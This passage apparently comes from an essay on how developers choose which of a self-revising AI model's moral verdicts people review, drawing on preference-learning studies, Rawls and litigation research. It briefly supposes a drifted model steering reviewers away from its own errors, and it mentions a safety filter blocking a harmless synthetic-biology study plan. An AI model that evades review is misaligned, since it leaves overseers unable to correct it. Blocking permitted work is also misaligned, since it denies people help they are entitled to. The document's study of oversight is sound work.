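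The studies also differ in how many labels they used. A good selection rule can help much more when choosing 50 pairs out of 3,000 than when choosing around 10,000 training examples, because a random sample that large will cover most kinds of prompt. Lin and colleagues add that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models. Neither study used a model with more than 7 billion parameters, and neither had people label the new answers.

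### Close calls or clear differences

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared nine selection methods on the same prompts, with answers from 30 models and labels from an AI judge. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set of labels and measured its average score on tests of mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general quality. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain outcome raised the score by 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. Two new methods, designed to pair a good answer with a much worse one, raised it by 0.120 and 0.127. With these methods, 5,000 to 10,000 labels gave better results than 60,000 labels on random pairs.

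When Melikidze and colleagues instead used the uncertain pairs to train a reward model, it did about as well as one trained on random pairs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) recommends asking about near-ties and gives a guarantee on the number of labels needed, but it too is about learning a reward model. Close calls can help a reward model learn exactly where the boundary lies, but a model that has to produce good answers seems to learn better from clear contrasts.

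The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also selected for large gaps, so its failure is odd. One likely reason is that all the answers came from a single model, so even the largest gaps may have been small. The model also estimated those gaps itself, whereas Melikidze and colleagues used a separate reward model that they updated with every batch of labels. A self-revising model that chooses its own training cases would have both disadvantages.

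If this carries over to moral verdicts, the best cases for correcting a model are flips on which people clearly favour one side. The missed wedding would be a poor choice, because people may be as divided about it as the model's verdicts are. But the developer still needs some divided cases, because a model trained only on clear majorities gets no examples of disagreement and may become confident about questions that divide people. The developer could train the model on the full spread of answers to the divided cases.

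### Labels chosen for an earlier version

Selected cases reflect the weaknesses of the version that selected them. Lin and colleagues made two models by fine-tuning Gemma-2B on separate parts of a dataset, then trained both on each of three sets of preferences. The set that gave one model its highest win rate gave the other its lowest. Lin and colleagues take this as a reason to let each model choose its own data. It also means that cases selected by one version of a self-revising model may not suit the next version, which will be a different model.

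Suppose that version 5 gives too little weight to consent, so many of the flips in that round concern consent. Retraining fixes the problem, and the labels go into the archive. If version 6 then gives too little weight to honesty, the archive will contain plenty of labels on consent and few on honesty. Training on the whole archive could even make the model give consent too much weight. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Lowell and colleagues on the general problem that active learning data is tied to the model used to select it. Labels on random cases aren't tied to a model in this way, although they too go out of date when people change their minds.

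Successive versions of a model are probably more alike than Lin and colleagues' two models, which learned from different data. A revision that flips 1% of verdicts may leave most of the old labels as useful as before, but this is much less certain after dozens of revisions.

To test whether targeted labels correct a particular model better, a developer can retrain one copy of it on 600 labelled flips and another on 600 labelled random cases. The identity Δ = E[D·A] holds for any two versions, so people only have to judge cases on which the copies differ. If the copies differ on 4% of the pool and people prefer the first copy's verdict on 55% of those, the first copy is ahead by 0.04 × (0.55 − 0.45), or 0.4 percentage points. About 400 labels would give that estimate a standard error of 0.2 points. The comparison has to exclude every case that either copy trained on, since a copy may have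 memorised the answer. The developer should also repeat each retraining run several times, because one collapsed run could decide the result.

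## Which parts of ethics stay checked by people?

When a developer retrains a model on selected cases, the next version will reverse its verdicts on different ones, and people see those in the following round. Over several rounds, the selection rule determines which moral subjects people keep checking and which they leave to the model.

### Three subjects and 800 labels

Suppose that in a pool of 100,000 cases, 60% are about everyday honesty, 10% about the allocation of scarce medical care, and 30% about the treatment of animals. A revision flips 1% of the honesty verdicts, 20% of the medical verdicts, and 2% of the animal verdicts. The developer picks 800 of the flips at random and sends them to people.

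| Subject | Cases | Flips | Labels | Share of labels | Chance that a given case reaches a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday honesty | 60,000 | 600 | 150 | 19% | 1 in 400 |
| Medical allocation | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 62% | 1 in 20 |
| Treatment of animals | 30,000 | 600 | 150 | 19% | 1 in 200 |

A medical case is 20 times as likely to reach a person as an honesty case.

This split is sensible for measuring change. If people side with the old version on 60% of the flips in every subject, the estimated change in agreement has a standard error of 0.9 percentage points for medical cases and 0.08 for honesty. The honesty estimate is more precise despite having fewer labels, because a 1% flip rate means agreement on honesty can't have changed by more than one percentage point. But people don't check any of the 59,400 honesty verdicts that stayed the same.

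Noise may account for some of medicine's share of the labels. Suppose null tests show that indecision accounts for 15 of the 20 points in the medical flip rate, and for half a point in each of the other two subjects. That would leave about 300 real changes in honesty, 500 in medicine and 450 in the treatment of animals. If the developer divided the labels in those proportions, medicine would get 40% of them instead of 62%, and animals 36% instead of 19%.

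Leaving noise aside again, suppose the developer retrains the model on the 800 labels and the medical verdicts become steadier. The next revision flips only 4% of them, while the rates for honesty and animals stay at 1% and 2%. The 800 labels now cover half of the 1,600 flips: 300 on honesty, 200 on medicine and 300 on animals. Medicine's share of the labels has fallen from 62% to 25%. The model flips verdicts on animals no more often than before, but a case about animals is now twice as likely to reach a person, because each subject's share of the labels also depends on how many verdicts flip in the other subjects.

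The medical verdicts may now match what people want, or they may only have stopped changing. Either way, human review shifts to other cases. After both rounds, at least 98% of the honesty cases, 96% of the animal cases and 76% of the medical cases have had no chance of reaching a person, because the model's verdict on them has never flipped.

### What each score favours

Flipped verdicts tend to concern whatever subject the developer is revising. While a developer is trying to make a model less severe about white lies, most flips will concern honesty, and human judges will see few cases about anything else.

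Choosing cases by low confidence favours dilemmas, and this bias can grow over successive rounds. Snijders, Kiela and Margatina (2023), in *Investigating Multi-source Active Learning for Natural Language Inference*, trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They began with 500 labelled examples and added 500 in each of seven rounds. Random selection added mostly easy examples. Selection by uncertainty also favoured easy examples at first, but later shifted towards hard and "impossible" ones. An example counted as impossible if a model trained on the whole pool gave its labelled answer an average probability of 25% or less over the course of training. In two of the three datasets, impossible examples were more likely to have a wrong label or no clear answer.

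*Mind Your Outliers!* (2021) describes the same tendency to select hard examples when models answer questions about images. In both studies, selecting by uncertainty worked better than selecting at random once the researchers had removed the hardest examples from the pool. A developer can't easily remove those examples, because Snijders and colleagues needed correct labels for the whole pool to identify them.

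In ethics, a case without a clear answer may be a real dilemma, such as the missed wedding, and worth asking people about. But a developer who always selects the cases where the model has low confidence could learn a lot about what people think of dilemmas and never find out whether people still object to ordinary cheating.

Selecting cases for novelty favours rare ones, some of them bizarre. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept such cases, including one in which a user asks for a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust to be rewritten in Gen-Z slang and emojis. People's answers might be interesting, but they would settle few other cases. The chatbot trained on a dead employee's emails is equally novel and could be commonplace in five years. The developer can't use a novelty score to predict which unusual cases will become common.

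Choosing cases by disagreement within a committee tends to select subjects on which companies treat their models differently, even if the difference isn't moral. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet often responded differently to questions about biology. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a safety filter on Opus, which blocked even a request for a plan to study synthetic biology. A person who labelled such a case would be reviewing the filter more than the model's ethics.

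### Why Rawls set hesitation aside

One of the best-known methods in moral philosophy begins with the cases that these scores pass over. The philosopher John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, proposed testing moral principles against the "considered judgments" of competent people. A set of principles passes if someone who applied it consistently would reach the same judgments, case by case. Several of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment are close to the reverse of a selection score:

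| Rawls's condition | What a developer's score selects |
|---|---|
| The case is likely to arise in ordinary life | Novelty: cases unlike any in the archive |
| The case is not especially difficult, and the judge feels certain | Low confidence: cases on which the model wavers |
| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way at other times and places | Flips and committee disagreement: cases on which versions or models differ |

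In Rawls's example, a third of competent judges decide a question one way, a third decide it the other way and the rest don't know, so none of their answers would count. Most case pools would also fail his requirement that conflicts of interest be real, which excludes all hypothetical cases.

The revised edition of Rawls's 1971 book *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999) no longer lists all these conditions but still allows us to discard judgments "made with hesitation", because they are more likely to be mistaken. We are confident that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, and any acceptable theory of justice has to fit those convictions, which Rawls calls "provisional fixed points". We are much less sure how a society should distribute wealth and authority, so we look to the theory for guidance there.

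A developer who sends people only uncertain cases does nearly the opposite of what Rawls did, because people then judge only where their judgment is least dependable. The contrast isn't exact. Rawls was concerned with hesitation in people, whereas the score measures it in a model, and the comparisons of models with people showed that a model can be certain about a question that divides people. Rawls also wanted to find principles worth accepting, whereas the developer wants to know how far a model agrees with people, including where people hesitate.

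Many philosophers think that Rawls's filter is a mistake even for its original purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit together, reports Joseph Raz's objection to it. Raz argues that we may well reject a judgment we have little confidence in after reflection, but that is no reason to discard it beforehand. T. M. Scanlon offers a milder defence of the filter, which is that nobody has time to account for every judgment. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, argue that the filter can get in the way of moral progress. They use Sem de Maagt's example of a time when most people regarded homosexuality as a sin, and someone who disagreed may well have done so hesitantly.

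Edward's *Outline of a paradox of moral hesitation* adds that people sometimes hesitate because they are judging well. If one option is only slightly better than another, a sensitive judge will notice how close they are and may hesitate. Edward compares a large set of hesitant judgments to a lottery, in which each ticket will probably lose but one will win. Suppose that ten hesitant judgments each have a 40% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, so a theory that contradicts all of them is probably wrong somewhere. For the same reason, a few hundred labels on difficult flips can be informative even if no single label is reliable.

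These are good reasons to include hesitant judgments, but they don't justify excluding confident ones, as a developer does by sending people only the least certain cases.

### How often do settled judgments need checking?

A developer could reply that the model has already learned the settled judgments. It learned from human labels that cheating a blind customer is wrong, and it gives that verdict every time, so one more person's agreement would add almost nothing. The label would be more useful on a case whose answer nobody can predict. On this view, an occasional check of the settled cases is enough.

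The reply is right about the value of a single label, but people can change their minds while the model's verdict stays the same. Suppose people now reject 3% of the 29,400 animal verdicts that didn't flip, and this rises to 8% over the next five years as more people come to object to farming practices that the model labels acceptable. People would then reject almost 1,500 more of these verdicts, even though none of them had flipped.

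An occasional check can catch this if it is large enough. In a random sample of 100 of these verdicts, people would reject about three at the start and about eight after five years. If opinion hadn't changed, eight or more rejections would occur only about 1% of the time. With a sample of 20, the expected number of rejections would rise from 0.6 to 1.6, and the developer would have no reason to notice. The developer could combine small samples from several rounds, but would then discover the change later.

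Rawls's fixed points are provisional and can be revised. People can be confident and badly mistaken, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so a drop in support for an old conviction may mean that people's views have improved. The developer needs to know about the drop either way, because the model is still giving the old verdict.

Courts also leave most matters to settlement. Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the disputes that reach trial are not a representative sample of all disputes. In their model, which Klerman and Lee (2025) explain in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, the two sides settle unless they expect sufficiently different results, so judges see mostly close cases. Each side estimates, with some error, how far the defendant's conduct was from the legal limit. If the plaintiff thinks it was exactly at the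 limit, and the defendant's estimate is more favourable to the defence by one standard deviation of that error, they will put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and 16%, and may well go to trial. If both estimates are two standard deviations more favourable to the defence, the chances are 2.2% and 0.1%, and the two sides have little reason to go to trial.

Priest and Klein also predicted that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs would win about half of all trials whatever the legal standard. Klerman and Lee find only modest support for this prediction, although research has largely confirmed that trials are unrepresentative. New York may be an exception. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) found that settlements and court awards there were very similar, though models that assume selection could also explain those data.

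The 50% prediction has a counterpart in moral audits. If a model is evenly split on a case and its uncertainty matches people's, they will reject its verdict about half the time, however good or bad the model is on other cases. Each side in a lawsuit has something to lose and can refuse a bad settlement, but when two versions of a model agree on a verdict, the people it affects have had no chance to object.

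### Four remedies and their costs

A developer can spread the labels more widely in several ways. This table shows where the 800 labels from the first round would go:

| Use of the 800 labels | Honesty | Medicine | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on flips | 150 | 500 | 150 |
| 560 on flips, 240 on random cases from the pool | 249 | 374 | 177 |
| 560 on flips, 80 on random cases from each subject | 185 | 430 | 185 |
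| All on flips, with medical errors counted as four times as harmful | 52 | 696 | 52 |
| All on flips, with errors about animals counted as four times as harmful | 96 | 320 | 384 |

A permanent random share, as in the second row, is the simplest remedy. It gives every case some chance of reaching a person, and the developer can use the known inclusion probabilities to combine the random labels with those on flips. Rawls makes a similar point about moral theories. All of them probably contain mistakes, so a single counterexample may teach us nothing new, and it is more useful to know how common and how serious the mistakes are. A random sample can show how common they are, which a collection of difficult cases can't do. However, the random share leaves 240 fewer labels for flips, which makes the estimate of change about 20% less precise. Small subjects also get few of the random labels, with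 only 24 going to medicine.

A minimum quota for each subject solves that problem. With a quota of 80 random cases, medicine gets more than three times as many random labels as before, while honesty gets 80 instead of 144. The estimate for the whole pool becomes somewhat less precise, because honesty makes up most of the pool. The developer has to fill the quotas with random cases because, if flips counted towards them, all three subjects would already have met the quota in the first row of the table, and people would still see no unchanged verdicts.

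Quotas require many labels when there are many subjects. Zhang and colleagues compared models on 26 categories of values, and a quota of 80 for each would take 2,080 labels. Filling a quota doesn't guarantee good coverage, either. A developer could fill the animal quota with 80 cases about caged hens and have none about pets, zoos or laboratory mice. *Value Imprint* (2024), an audit of three datasets used to train models on preferred answers, warns that when a value has few examples, those examples also have little variety.

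A third remedy is to ask people about the same clear cases in every round. Twenty cases from each subject would take 60 labels, or 7.5% of the budget. Suppose that 95% of people agree with the model's verdicts on the clear cases about animals. If a different person judges each of the 20 cases, about one person will disagree. If agreement falls to 80%, about four will. Four or more would disagree less than 2% of the time if agreement were still 95%. A small set can therefore reveal a large fall in agreement, but only on the kinds of case it contains.

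If the developer chooses cases for the set because everyone in a small group agreed on them, agreement will probably be a little lower the next time, simply because some of the first agreement was luck. The second round of answers is therefore a fairer baseline. The cases must also stay out of the model's training data, or the model may learn the right answers to those cases and nothing more.

A case should stay in the set even if people start to disagree about it, because the set exists to detect that kind of change. Zhang and colleagues use vaccines to illustrate how a topic can move from apparent scientific consensus into political dispute. The developer can add new clear cases alongside the disputed ones.

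The last remedy is to give more labels to cases where a wrong verdict could do more harm. A bad answer about who gets a ventilator could lead to a death, while most bad answers about white lies do much less harm. But the split depends heavily on how the developer weights each kind of error, as the last two rows of the table show. A developer who counts medical errors as four times as harmful as the others sends 87% of the labels to medicine and 6.5% to animals. If errors about animals get the extra weight instead, animals receive 48% of the labels.

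Choosing between these weights means deciding how much animal suffering matters, which is one of the questions the audit is supposed to put to people. The developer should therefore have people set the weights rather than the model under audit, and they should do so before they know which verdicts have flipped. A model that had come to discount animal suffering would rate errors about it as harmless, and so steer reviewers away from the verdicts where it had drifted. Weighting by harm still can't get a case reviewed if that case has no chance of selection, so it works best when a share of cases is also chosen at random.

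### The list of subjects is a moral choice

Quotas, sets of clear cases and reports that break results down by subject all need a list of subjects. Suppose the developer splits medical allocation into organ transplants, intensive care and drug funding. There are now five subjects instead of three, so dividing the 240 quota labels equally gives each subject 48. Medicine's share rises from 80 labels to 144 and the share for animals falls from 80 to 48, although the cases and the model's verdicts have not changed.

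Someone also has to decide which category each case belongs to. The lie to the man with dementia could go under honesty or under care for the sick. If it goes under honesty, it is one case among thousands of everyday lies, and a change in how the model judges cases about people with dementia could be too small to notice in the average.

Combining subjects in one category can hide that people never checked one of them. *Value Imprint* has a single category called "Justice & Human/Animal Rights", which made up between 0.04% and 1.76% of the datasets it audited. A random sample of 800 cases from a pool with those proportions would contain between zero and about 14 from this category. A quota would raise the number, but the developer could fill it with human rights cases alone and report that people had checked the category.

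Ready-made lists of topics reflect the purposes of whoever made them. Zhang and colleagues were looking for problems on sensitive topics, so they sorted their scenarios under headings such as biological safety, chemical safety, cybersecurity, politics, child grooming and mental illness, many of them inspired by AI companies' usage policies. They added philosophical and moral reasoning because they were studying conflicts between values. The list is reasonable for finding risky requests, but if a moral audit used it to set quotas, honesty, medical allocation and the treatment of animals would all fall under "moral reasoning" and together get the same number of labels as cybersecurity.

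The list of 3,307 values is much more detailed, but it leaves out any value that Claude models never expressed in conversation. If a self-revising model also sorts its own cases by subject, a revision could move cases from one subject to another, which would change the flip rate for each subject even if no verdict changed.

A developer can reduce the influence of any one list by publishing it, asking people outside the company what is missing, and reporting results under two or three lists. If the results show a drop in agreement about animals under one list but not under another, readers can see that the second list's grouping hid the drop.

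The permanent random share doesn't depend on a list, which is a good reason to keep it even when the developer also uses quotas. But it can only include cases that are already in the pool. Zhang and colleagues note that genuine biological and chemical risks are underrepresented among their scenarios, because safety measures stopped the models from writing many of them. A pool of real conversations would have different gaps. People often ask chatbots about their own quarrels and white lies, so cases about honesty may well make up 60% of such a pool. Cases about hens, or about patients too ill to type, would enter it only when someone else brings them up.
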